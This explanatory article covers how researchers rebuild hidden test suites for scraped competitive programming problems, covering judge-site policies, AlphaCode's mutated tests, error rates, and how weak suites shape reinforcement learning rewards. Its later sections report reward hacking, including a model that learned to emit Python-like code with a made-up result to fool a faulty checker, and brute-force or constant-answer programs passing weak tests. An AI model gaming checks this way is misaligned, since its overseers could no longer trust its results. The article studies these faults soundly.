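# Rebuilding hidden test suites for scraped competitive programming problems

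## What judge sites keep hidden and what scraping recovers

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write programs to solve short, precisely worded problems within a time limit. Contestants submit their programs to an online judge, a website that runs each one on a set of tests and returns a verdict. The first contests took place in the 1970s. The best-known today are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which attracts almost 60,000 students a year, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils. Codeforces, one of the most popular judge sites, holds weekly contests for tens of thousands of people.

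Competitive programming problems have become standard material for training and evaluating language models that write code, because a computer can mark the answers. Researchers scrape problem statements and old solutions from judge sites by the thousand, but most sites show only a few tests and hide the rest. Anyone who wants to mark new programs on scraped problems therefore has to rebuild the missing tests, and a badly rebuilt set will pass programs that the original judge would have failed.

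### How a contest problem is set and judged

In a typical contest, individuals or teams have about three hours to solve five to ten problems, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022), which describes DeepMind's early system for solving such problems. Contestants may submit in several languages, most often C++ or Python. A failed submission incurs a penalty, and the contestant does not necessarily learn why it failed.

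Backspace, a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty that Li and colleagues reprint, shows the parts of a problem. The statement concerns two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. A typist works through s from left to right and may, in place of typing any letter, press the backspace key, which deletes the last letter still standing. Can the typist end up with t? The program must print YES or NO. After the story come the input constraints, the setters' promise about what the program will have to face: up to 100,000 pairs of strings in a single test, no string longer than 100,000 letters, and no more than 200,000 letters in total. The program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Last come the sample tests, the few inputs and outputs that everyone can see. Backspace has one, with four pairs of strings in it:

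| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES |

Suppose a contestant submits a program that prints YES whenever s ends with t, and NO otherwise. It gets all four sample pairs right but fails on other inputs. For example, the typist can get "a" from "abc" by typing the first two letters and pressing backspace in place of the third, yet "abc" does not end in "a". Another contestant might fill in a table with one cell for every pair of positions in s and t. That method can give the right answer every time, and it finishes at once on strings of a few dozen letters. For two strings of 100,000 letters, though, the table has ten billion cells, too many to fill one by one in two seconds, or to store in 256 megabytes even at one bit each. Because the sample catches neither program, problem setters write hidden tests, which the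 judge uses for its verdict but does not print in the statement. They include small, unusual cases to catch the first kind of mistake and very large ones to catch the second.

The judge runs the submission on the hidden tests and compares its output with the expected output. A program that gets every test right within the limits receives the verdict "accepted" (some sites write "correct"). The other verdicts state how a program failed:

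- Wrong answer: the output does not match, or, for problems with numerical answers, falls outside the permitted tolerance.
- Time limit exceeded: under ICPC Hong Kong's *Judging Notes* (2024), a program gets this verdict if it runs too long on at least one test.
- Memory limit exceeded: the program used more memory than the problem permits.
- Runtime error: the program crashed.

Some competitions award part marks. At the IOI, setters divide a problem into subtasks and the judge scores each one separately.

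Organisers keep tests secret during a contest because a contestant who knew them could store the answers in a program. The ICPC judges in Hong Kong refuse to answer questions about test data. Under IOI 2025's *Contest Rules*, a contestant who fails part of a subtask gets the number of one failing test and a one-line reason. ORAC, an Australian training site, lets users inspect their program's output on a sample case but keeps all other cases secret, even though nobody there is competing.

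### What the sites publish

Sites have less reason to keep tests secret after a contest, and their policies differ. Codeforces partially opened its tests around 2010. Its founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, announced that anyone could click on a submission and see the tests behind its verdict, but only the beginning of tests that were too large. The founder presented this as a first step toward downloadable archives containing the full tests or the programs that generate them, along with the setters' own solutions. Nine years later, a user asked under the same post where the full tests were.

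Codeforces still cuts off long tests, at approximately 400 characters according to Li and colleagues. *A kind request to Codeforces* (captainkhan, April 2026) describes a program that failed on the second test of a recent problem. That test contained about 9,260 small cases, and the program went wrong on the 441st. The site showed the expected and actual numbers for that case but replaced the rest of the input with an ellipsis. The cutoff therefore hides both the giant inputs that catch slow programs and the tiny cases that setters often pack by the thousand into one test, even though any one of those cases would fit on a line.

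In a 2010 post, Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov gave size as the only reason for truncating the tests, and a temporary one. He also did not want Codeforces problems to migrate to rival judges, so the licence printed below the post bars anyone from using the tests, or the generators, checkers and validators that come with them, on any open site that marks programs automatically. The licence allows individual practice and short on-site training camps.

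AtCoder, the main Japanese site, was far more open for most of a decade. Around 2016 rng_58 posted a link to a Dropbox folder meant to hold all the site's official tests. The tests in it were complete, but the folder lagged behind the contests, particularly the beginner rounds, which AtCoder prepared differently, and users spent years asking for missing files. AtCoder later closed the folder. In *Suspension of Test Case Publication*, it blamed "inappropriate use by some users" and gave one example, the copying of its judge system to other environments. The notice is undated, but it appears in AtCoder's *Post Archive* between the announcements of contests held on 14 and 21 December 2024. AtCoder called the suspension temporary and promised restrictions on how people may use the tests. A later comment under rng_58's post repeats that the tests should return but gives no date.

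So both sites object to someone else running a working copy of their judge. A laboratory that trains a model on AtCoder problems needs something very similar, though AtCoder's notice did not mention AI. AtCoder has since announced that from August 2026 it licenses its users' source code to AI companies as training data, including old submissions, unless the user opts out. The announcement covers only submitted programs, not tests.

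Other sites vary in what they release. LeetCode, a practice site popular with people preparing for job interviews, and Codeforces do not publicly release their hidden tests, according to *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from both sites' problems. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) makes its tests public, but lists AtCoder with Codeforces and LeetCode as platforms that do not. That was accurate when the paper was written, in August 2025, but a dataset builder who had copied AtCoder's Dropbox folder a year earlier would have had the official files. CSES, a Finnish collection of practice problems, lets users view in full the test their program failed, as the Codeforces user Psychotic_D_BKL pointed out when asking Codeforces to do the same.

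Such exceptions cover a minority of problems. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) gathered problems from 13 contest platforms for *HARDTESTGEN* and concluded that the human-written tests for most of these problems are proprietary and cannot be scraped.

### What a scraper ends up with

Li and colleagues built the CodeContests dataset to train AlphaCode, combining a new scrape of Codeforces with two older collections, Description2Code and CodeNet. They kept every test they could reach, both the samples in the problem statements and the hidden tests that Codeforces shows on its result pages after a contest ends. They also collected accepted and rejected human submissions. The figures below are averages per problem, with the share of correct submissions in brackets.

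| Split | Problems | Sample tests | Recovered hidden tests | C++ submissions | Python submissions | Java submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 13,328 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 493.4 (27%) | 281.1 (47%) | 147.9 (46%) |
| Validation | 117 | 1.5 | 12.9 | 231.6 (47%) | 137.2 (55%) | 131.1 (54%) |
| Test | 165 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 196.0 (45%) | 97.3 (54%) | 105.2 (51%) |

The training problems have an average of about fifteen hidden tests each, but for Codeforces problems these are only the tests short enough for the site to display in full. The site displays at most 400 characters of a test, while a legal input for Backspace can contain 200,000 letters. The table-filling program described earlier would need at most 40,000 cells for any test that fits in 400 characters, so it would pass them all. Li and colleagues also warn that some problems have far fewer tests than the average and that several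 tests may cover much the same case.

The submissions are more useful. Each training problem has about 920 of them on average, a little over a third of them correct, for a total of roughly 12 million programs with known verdicts. A correct program can act as a reference solution, since its output on any new legal input is the expected answer. When a problem has correct submissions, expected answers are therefore easy to get, but good inputs are still scarce. But only 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected came with at least one correct program, and they discarded the rest.

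Scrapers also miss setters' tools, such as the checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable when a problem has several valid answers. If a problem asks for any shortest route through a maze, comparing the output letter by letter with one stored route will fail contestants who found another. CodeContests has no problem-specific checkers. Wang and colleagues removed 1,920 of its 13,610 problems, about one in seven. Some had lost their statement, relied on a picture, had no correct submission, contained crawling errors, or gave no range for the input. Others were intact but unsuitable for automatic marking with fixed tests, such as interactive problems, in which the program and the judge exchange messages while running.

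Two other datasets recur in this literature. APPS, from 2021, has 10,000 problems and uses tests crawled from the web. TACO has 26,433 problems and uses test inputs that a language model wrote directly.

### Measuring a suite against the judge

A suite is the full set of tests used to judge programs for one problem, and a rebuilt suite is one that dataset builders make to replace the hidden tests. Researchers evaluate a rebuilt suite by running it on programs that the real judge has already judged and comparing the verdicts. They treat the judge's verdicts as correct, although some wrong programs pass official suites too.

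Disagreements fall into two kinds. A false positive is a wrong program that passes the suite, such as the Backspace program that only looks at how s ends. A false negative is a correct program that fails the suite, perhaps because a test breaks the input constraints or has the wrong expected output. Li and colleagues also distinguish slow positives, which give right answers and pass the suite but exceed the judge's time or memory limit. Studies that rely on the judge's accept-or-reject verdict count these as false positives, because the judge rejects slow programs as well as wrong ones.

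Here is an invented example with 1,000 submissions, of which the judge accepts 100.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt suite accepts | 95 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) |
| Rebuilt suite rejects | 5 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

Three ratios summarise such a table. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts. The true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct.

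TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 95 / 100 = 95%

TNR = TN / (TN + FP) = 810 / 900 = 90%

Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 95 / 185 ≈ 51%

The suite in the example looks respectable on the first two measures, yet nearly half the programs it accepts are wrong. The reason is that wrong programs outnumber correct ones nine to one, so even a small leak among them rivals the whole supply of correct programs. If p is the share of submissions that are correct, then

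Precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

When p is one tenth, this gives the 51% precision above. When p is one half, the same suite reaches 90%. Precision therefore depends on who is submitting as well as on the tests, and it tends to be lowest when a weak model attempts hard problems. TPR and TNR do not change with p, so they are easier to compare across studies. They still depend on which wrong programs the researchers collected, because a suite may reject every crude error and miss the subtle ones.

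Li and colleagues use "false positive rate" differently from statisticians, who normally mean 1 − TNR, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which is 10% in the example. Li and colleagues took problems that their model had apparently solved, read one accepted solution for each, and reported the share of those solutions that were wrong. This estimates 1 − precision, which is 49% in the example. By this measure, their headline rate fell from 62% to 4% after they added tests and dropped thinly tested problems.

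### Suites as rewards

Rebuilt suites matter most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model reads a problem and writes several candidate programs. The training software runs each candidate on the suite and sets its reward based on the results. A learning algorithm then makes the model more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones. Under the usual rule, which He and colleagues describe, a program earns the reward only if it passes every test, as in an ICPC contest. The cycle repeats over thousands of problems, and no person reads the programs.

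A handful of the model's programs can be submitted to the real judge, which has the real tests. He et al. did this to check how accurate their rebuilt suites were, but they ruled it out for rewards because it takes far too long. Their dataset has 26,600 problems, so a run that drew 16 programs for each would need about 426,000 verdicts for one pass.

The sites could not absorb such traffic and do not want it. AtCoder's *Regarding Judge Queue Delays and Future Measures* reported days of automated submissions beyond what the company's permanent judging machines could handle. AtCoder rents or runs enough machines for contests but cannot afford to keep that many going at other hours, so ordinary users had to wait. It responded by requiring a CAPTCHA for most submissions outside live rated contests. Codeforces users have described similar congestion. In *PLEASE BAN THE BOT*, RDFZchenyy (2025)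 complained of a queue full of accounts with random ten-character names and similar code, and of waiting about five minutes for a verdict the previous weekend. In *This is fine*, sc3developer (2026) counted hundreds of bots submitting AI-generated code in May 2026. Both users suspected that someone was testing or training a model, but neither could show who it was.

Scraping adds to the load. In April 2025, Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov wrote in *My Reply on "Mike, please stop ignoring your userbase"* that AI bots harvesting the site's data seemed to cause more than half of its outages. He does not allow bots to collect users' submissions for training, and he fights them with human-verification checks and bans, including several thousand bans in one day before a round. Later that year, WuHongxun proposed that Codeforces instead sell or license an official research dataset with tests and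 checkers. One reply quoted the site's terms of use, which forbid any use that affects other people's access. Another user doubted that a licence would stop anyone who found bots cheaper.

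## AlphaCode's audit and its mutated tests

Li and colleagues suspected that the tests they had scraped for AlphaCode were too few and too short, so they read some of the programs that had passed them and found that most were wrong. They then wrote software that made new tests by altering the old ones. Much of the later work on rebuilt suites starts from the resulting dataset, CodeContests, or compares its own tests with it. When the AlphaCode paper appeared in *Science* in December 2022, Google DeepMind (2022) advertised the dataset as including "extensive tests".

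### Fifty accepted programs, read by hand

For the audit, Li and colleagues used a small version of AlphaCode with about one billion parameters (the largest had 41 billion). The model wrote many programs for each problem in a dataset, and a problem counted as solved if at least one program passed every test. Li and colleagues picked 50 solved problems at random and read one passing program for each.

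They did this for APPS, for HumanEval (164 short Python tasks with handwritten tests), and for two versions of CodeContests. The "raw" version has only the scraped tests. The final version adds the generated tests and leaves out problems with too few tests. The last column below is the difference between the two before it.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Programs drawn per problem | Wrong | Wrong or slow | Slow only |
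|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | no time limits | n/a |
| CodeContests, raw | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% | 26% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% | 42% |

In the raw version, 31 of the 50 programs were wrong, 13 gave right answers too slowly, and only 6 were both correct and fast enough. In the final version, 2 were wrong, 21 were too slow, and 27 were correct and fast enough. Slow programs made up more of the final sample because the new tests had removed most of the wrong ones. Among programs with right answers, the slow share fell from 13 of 19 to 21 of 48.

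The 46% includes the 4%, but later papers do not always quote it that way. He and colleagues write that 46% of the programs that pass CodeContests are correct but too inefficient, but the audit's figure for that group is 42%. They also describe the 60% for APPS as a share of all passing programs, but Li and colleagues read one program per problem, so a problem with a thousand passing programs counted the same as a problem with one.

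A sample of 50 can establish large differences but not small ones. If two programs in 50 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 14%. For 23 in 50, it is about 33% to 60%. The fall from 62% to 4% is far too big to be luck, but the gap between APPS (60%) and raw CodeContests (62%) is a single program.

The number of programs drawn matters too, because one passing program is enough to make a problem count as solved. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, so that it never writes a correct program, but each attempt has a small chance f of being wrong and passing anyway. If the model makes k independent attempts, the chance that it appears to solve the problem is

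1 − (1 − f)^k.

If f is one in 100,000, the model appears to solve the problem 0.2% of the time with 200 attempts, 9.5% of the time with 10,000, and practically always with a million. Every such "solution" is a false positive, so heavy sampling increases the number of problems wrongly counted as solved. Li and colleagues point out that this makes their comparison harsher on CodeContests than on the other two datasets, which had fewer attempts and easier problems. The 4% rate therefore depends on the model and the number of attempts as well as the test suites. Someone who draws ten programs from a much stronger model should expect a lower rate, since more of the programs that pass will be correct.

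The audit of CodeContests covered only its validation problems. The training problems, which people later used for reinforcement learning, have an average of 79 generated tests each, compared with 190 for the validation problems. Li and colleagues also did not remove training problems with too few tests, so the 4% figure may not apply to them.

### How the mutation works

The method needs existing test inputs and a stock of correct human solutions. For each problem, the software did the following:

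1. Take an existing test input and change it at random. It could flip bits in a binary input, raise or lower an integer, or swap or replace characters in a string.
2. Run 30 correct solutions on the changed input.
3. If all 30 print the same output, keep the input and store that output as the expected answer. Otherwise throw the input away.
4. Stop after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time, whichever comes first.

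Mutation can work well on Backspace, the typing problem described earlier. The last pair in its sample test is "aababa" and "ababa", with the answer YES. Swapping the first two letters of the second string gives "baaba", which the typist cannot produce, so the answer becomes NO. The new test is legal and took no effort to write.

Li and colleagues report that complicated input formats kept them from reaching 200 tests for 6.3% of problems. That figure fits the validation and test problems, which average 190 and 193 generated tests, but it cannot be right for the training problems, which average 79. If nearly 94% of the training problems had 200 generated tests each, the average would be at least 187.

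After generating the tests, Li and colleagues filtered the validation and test problems. They kept a problem only if it had at least five hidden or generated tests, with at least two different outputs among them, so that a program could not pass by always printing YES. This is a weak requirement, because five tests with YES or NO answers allow only 32 patterns of answers, and a million varied programs are likely to include a wrong one that gets all five right. Most problems had far more than five tests, so few depended on the minimum. The final version has both the new tests and the filter, so the audit does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

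### Changes that make an input illegal

The mutations are made without using the problem statement, so they can produce invalid inputs. The first line of the Backspace sample is 4, the number of string pairs that follow. If a mutation changes it to 5, the fifth pair is missing. A Python program will usually crash when it tries to read the missing line, while a C++ program may continue with empty strings and print a fifth answer.

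Other illegal inputs look perfectly normal. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, in which a program receives a list of arrows between numbered points and must print the points in an order that makes every arrow lead forward. The statement promises that the arrows never form a loop, because then no such order would exist. Suppose a test has four points and these three arrows:

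4 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → 3

The only valid order is 4, 1, 2, 3. Now let a mutation lower the 4 in the first arrow by one:

3 → 1, 1 → 2, 2 → 3

The three arrows form a loop. There are still three of them, and all the numbers are still between 1 and 4, so the problem can't be detected from the format alone.

Two methods that are both correct on every legal input can behave differently on this one. The first, a standard method, repeatedly prints any point that has no arrow coming in from an unprinted point. It prints 4, which no longer has any arrows, and then gets stuck. The second starts at point 1, follows the arrows until it runs out of new points, does the same from any point it has missed, and prints the points in the reverse of the order in which it finished with them. It prints 4, 1, 2, 3, as before.

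If the 30 solutions include both methods, their outputs differ and the software discards the test. If all 30 use the first method, they all output "4", and the software stores that as the expected answer. Every program that uses the second method then fails the problem. Agreement among correct programs is good evidence for the answer when the input is legal, but it does not show that the input is legal.

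Wang and colleagues measured how often CodeContests tests violate the constraints in the problem statement. They had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input meets those constraints, and ran the validators on 1.18 million tests. Only 67.1% were legal. They describe all of these tests as generated, but the total is about 101 for each of their 11,690 problems, which is the size of an average full suite. The total therefore seems to include the official tests, nearly all of which should be legal. If so, more than a third of the mutated tests are illegal.

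A model wrote the validators, so they could be wrong in some cases. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) repeated the check in *CodeHacker* on 2,000 problems, using validators that a model had attacked and repaired. People reviewed every validator that changed. The researchers found 71.4% of the tests legal, so validator errors probably explain little of the total.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of giving a model thousands of attempts at a problem, had already reported incorrect tests, though Wang and colleagues believed that earlier research had overlooked them. For the 122 CodeContests test problems that came with Python solutions, it ran those solutions against each problem's test suite. For 35 of the problems, at least one solution marked correct failed. Some mutated inputs contained a zero where the problem statement required a positive integer. In other cases the problem allowed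 several answers and the suite accepted only one.

Illegal tests can also make a suite look stricter than it is, because wrong programs crash on them too. Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. The effect was small in CodeContests+, the rebuilt dataset by Wang and colleagues, where removing the illegal inputs lowered the TNR from 82.18% to 82.08% on problems with several valid answers. But under half a percent of the tests in CodeContests+ were illegal, compared with over a quarter in the original CodeContests, where the effect could be much larger.

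### Problems that almost no program can pass

Wang and colleagues also ran human submissions through the CodeContests suites. They chose 10,166 problems with at least ten correct and ten incorrect submissions, and took up to a hundred of each kind per problem, for a total of 1.72 million programs. On more than 4,000 of the problems, about two in five, the suite had a TPR of at most 0.1, meaning it rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The same suites had TNRs of at least 0.9, but this doesn't show that they were good at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, since a suite that rejects everything has a TNR of 1.

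A moderate share of bad tests can do this much damage because a program has to pass every test. If a suite has 33 illegal tests and a correct program has an independent 5% chance of failing each one, it passes all 33 with probability 0.95^33, or about 18%. The 30-program check doesn't rule out such a result. An average training problem has about 330 correct submissions, so even if the same 30 pass every generated test, the other 300 or so can still fail.

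The first cause Wang and colleagues identify is illegal inputs, which make correct programs crash or print meaningless output. The second is the lack of checkers for problems with several valid answers, which can make a suite reject correct programs even if all its inputs are legal. For example, if a problem asks for an ordering of four unconnected points, all 24 orders are correct, but a suite that stores only one will fail programs that print any of the others.

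Li and colleagues knew about the second cause. They assumed that a problem had several valid answers if, on some test, correct human solutions gave at least five different outputs, or if two different outputs each came from more than one solution. About a quarter of the validation problems met this condition. They stored whichever output most human solutions produced for these problems, and warned that AlphaCode's real performance might be better than its score. They had also tried accepting any output that a human solution had produced, but this let many more wrong programs pass, although fewer correct ones failed.

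Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 4,000 problems each cause ruined, but we can estimate a rough bound. They too estimate that a quarter of Codeforces problems have several valid answers. If that holds for their 10,166 problems, missing checkers could have ruined at most about 2,500. Illegal inputs would then account for at least about 1,500, and probably more, because many multiple-answer problems must have been unaffected.

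Results from Shi and colleagues support the same conclusion. After they removed illegal inputs from the CodeContests suites, the suites accepted 98.96% of correct programs on 1,000 problems with a single valid answer. For such problems, illegal inputs seem to have caused almost all the wrong rejections. On 1,000 problems with several valid answers, the suites accepted only 84.73% of correct programs, even with illegal inputs removed and a proper checker added, so something else causes them to reject about 15%. CodeContests+ accepted 96.62% under the same conditions, which suggests that the remaining fault is in the stored CodeContests tests, perhaps in their expected outputs, rather than in the checkers.

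The 2022 audit could not have found any of this because Li and colleagues read only programs that had passed. A problem on which nothing passes never counts as solved, so the worst suites in the dataset could not enter the sample of 50. A suite can also have a low false positive rate because it is too hard to pass. Interpreting the 4% false positive rate therefore also requires the rate at which correct programs were rejected, which was not available for the whole dataset until three years later.

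### Why slow programs still pass

The mutated tests caught wrong answers much better than they caught slow programs, mainly because their inputs were short. The mutations start from scraped inputs, which are short because Codeforces does not show long tests in full, and none of the changes that Li and colleagues list makes an input much longer. For example, swapping letters in a Backspace test does not change the length of either string, so the table-filling program described earlier still finishes at once.

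Changing the numbers does not help much either. Many inputs give the length of a list and then the list itself, so raising the length from 10 to 100,000 makes the input invalid unless other changes add 99,990 numbers at the end. A series of small random changes will almost never do both.

Mutation has a better chance against slow programs that do a lot of work on a short input. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, discuss a Codeforces problem whose input is three integers, a, b and c. The program must decide whether some number of a's and some number of b's add up to c. One solution tries up to 10,000 values for each count and stops early if it finds a match. A match exists when a = 2, b = 4 and c = 10,000. Lowering c by one removes the match, because two even numbers cannot add up to an odd one, so the program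 has to work through nearly all of its 100 million combinations.

Yang and colleagues also tested random mutation directly, on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 CodeContests problems. They compared AFL++, a general-purpose fuzzer that mutates inputs and favours those that reach new parts of a program, with their own system, WEDGE. In WEDGE, a language model analyses each program, describes the conditions that slow it down, and writes a mutator that respects the input format. The figures show how many times more processor instructions the programs executed on the new tests than on the existing CodeContests tests.

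| Method | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ alone | 0.99× | 30× |
| WEDGE's mutators, without its conditions inserted in the program | 1.13× | 159× |
| WEDGE, complete | 1.65× | 363× |

For the typical program, an hour of plain fuzzing with AFL++ found no input that ran slower than the existing CodeContests tests. Yang and colleagues blame the standard mutators, which ignore the input constraints and so produce mostly invalid inputs. This is only indirect evidence about AlphaCode's tests, because AFL++ is cruder than AlphaCode's procedure, which at least treats integers as integers. It does suggest that the problem is blind changes more than mutation itself, because mutators written for the particular problem did better even without the rest of WEDGE. The averages are far above the medians because a minority of programs slowed down enormously.

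Slow solutions were common in AlphaCode's output. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) ran AlphaCode programs on newly generated inputs, and 8 of the 22 C++ programs and 5 of the 22 Python programs took more than five seconds. Those that timed out had unnecessary nested loops and came from the harder problems. One C++ program used over 8,000 megabytes of memory. For comparison, the limit for the problem Backspace is 256 megabytes.

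For AlphaCode's headline result, Li and colleagues submitted its programs to Codeforces, where the real tests applied, instead of relying on their own suites. DeepMind did the same with AlphaCode 2. The *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2023) also mentions an updated CodeContests with about 15,000 problems and better, hand-curated tests for the validation problems only.

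## How a weak suite rewards wrong programs in training

In reinforcement learning, the rebuilt suite determines every reward, whereas DeepMind could submit AlphaCode's finished programs to Codeforces for judging. How much a weak suite harms training depends on how often the model can solve the problem correctly and whether the suite consistently passes the same kinds of wrong program.

### Easy problems and hard problems

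Suppose each program that the model writes for a problem has probability p of being correct. Correct programs pass at the true positive rate and wrong ones pass at a rate of 1 − TNR, so

Pass rate = TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p).

This is the denominator of the earlier formula for precision. The same invented suite, with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 90%, gives these results:

| Chance that a program is correct (p) | Pass rate | Share of passing programs that are correct |
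|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 14.3% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 27.0% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 99% |

When the model solves one attempt in twenty, only a third of the rewards go to correct programs. Wrong programs therefore earn the largest share of rewards on hard problems, where the model also has the most to learn. For 90% of the rewards to go to correct programs, the suite would have to reject 99.4% of wrong ones.

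The top row is the worst case, a problem the model cannot solve. A perfect suite would fail every attempt, but this one rewards one wrong program in ten. Among eight independent attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one passes.

### Scoring each program against its group

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes each reward relative: the training software compares each program with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, write that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, popularised RLVR. Each program gets a score called its advantage:

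Advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A group of eight programs might contain one correct program, three wrong ones that pass a weak suite, and four wrong ones that fail it. The correct program and the three wrong ones that pass each get a reward of 1, and the other four get 0.

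| Programs | Advantage with a perfect suite | Advantage with the weak suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | +2.65 | +1 |
| 3 wrong, pass the weak suite | −0.38 | +1 |
| 4 wrong, fail the weak suite | −0.38 | −1 |

With the weak suite, half the group passes, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5 and every passing program gets a boost of +1. Three quarters of the total boost goes to wrong programs, and the correct program loses most of its own. In general, if k programs out of G pass, each of them gets √((G − k) / k), which shrinks with every extra false positive.

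If all eight programs in a group pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Themis*, ran into this problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The average reward quickly rose towards 1, the advantages fell almost to zero, and the model hardly changed. They blame false positives, though some of the problems may have been too easy. Training went better after they filtered the data, but they removed easy problems and thinly tested ones together, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

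### Which wrong programs gain

The gaps in a suite determine which wrong programs it rewards. For Backspace, short tests reward the brute-force program that fills in a table, and tests without unusual cases reward a program that only checks whether s ends with t. If every expected answer is NO, a program that always prints NO passes.

A program that always prints the same answer can also earn some reward from a better suite if the reward is partial. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on entirely synthetic contest problems and set the reward to the fraction of tests passed. If half the tests of a yes-or-no problem have the answer NO, a program that always prints NO gets half the reward, whereas it would get none under the all-or-nothing rule.

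Brute force probably gains the most, because it is usually easier to think of than the efficient solution and gives right answers on every small input. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats GRPO as a competition among approaches to a problem and shows that, among the correct approaches, the one the model used most often at the start eventually takes over. A brute-force program that always passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so if the model starts out writing brute force more often than the efficient solution, the same mathematics predicts that brute force will take over.

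That prediction assumes unlimited training on one problem. Real runs are shorter and cover thousands of problems, some of which have large tests that brute-force programs fail.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Rad and colleagues mainly study random errors, in which every wrong program has the same chance of passing. Their results are fairly reassuring. They summarise a suite by Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

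J = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1.

On average, a correct program's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, the model keeps improving until, in theory, it is always correct, but a smaller J slows the improvement. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. The example suite has a J of 0.85, so in this theory it only slows learning.

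Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. False positives probably did more harm because, under the formula, they bring the pass rate of a usually wrong model closer to one half, which raises σ and shrinks the gap between correct and wrong programs.

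A model can improve even when two thirds of its rewards go to wrong programs, because correct programs get a higher average advantage. At p = 0.05, a correct program passes the example suite 95% of the time and gets an average advantage of +2.31, while a wrong program passes 10% of the time and averages −0.12. Wrong programs collect most of the rewards because there are so many more of them.

A test suite does not make random errors, though. Unless a program runs close to the time limit, it gets the same verdict every time. So suppose instead that brute force makes up a tenth of the wrong programs and always passes, while all other wrong programs always fail. The suite's TPR, TNR and J are the same as before, but the advantages are very different:

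| Program | Random errors | Only brute force slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.31 | +2.31 |
| Brute force | −0.12 | +2.45 |
| Other wrong programs | −0.12 | −0.41 |

Brute-force programs now pass slightly more often than correct ones, because correct programs still fail 5% of the time. Brute-force programs are also nearly twice as common. A suite with a TNR of 90% may therefore only slow learning, or it may train the model to write brute-force programs.

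Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error experimentally. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task with an exact checker, and planted faults in the checker. Moderate random noise delayed learning but made little difference to the final score. Repeatable false positives did more harm:

- When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, almost every answer passed by about step 50. Learning then stalled below the level that clean rewards produced.
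- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with clean rewards.
- When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, in place of doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues also found that the checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, since training could collapse even if the fault was rare at first. Whether the model learned to exploit a fault depended on how often it triggered the fault by chance and how much reward it gained by repeating the trigger. It did not learn to use a word that earned the false reward only half the time. The experiments used planted faults in an arithmetic task, so the figures don't carry over to contest problems. The checker that accepted near misses is the closest match to a weak suite, and with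 that checker learning stalled but did not collapse.

Across the wider literature, Gupta and Joshi also conclude that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find an error and repeat it. Random noise can also do harm. When researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, although J was still 0.4. In a run of fixed length, a delay in learning also lowers the final score.

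One experiment on ordinary leaky tests found almost no harm. C. Zhang (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi review, trained a model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. This fits the pass-rate formula because MBPP is easy. The 7-billion-parameter models that Ye and colleagues used already solved about three quarters of it or more before reinforcement learning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about contest problems that a model rarely solves.

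### Why the training record does not show it

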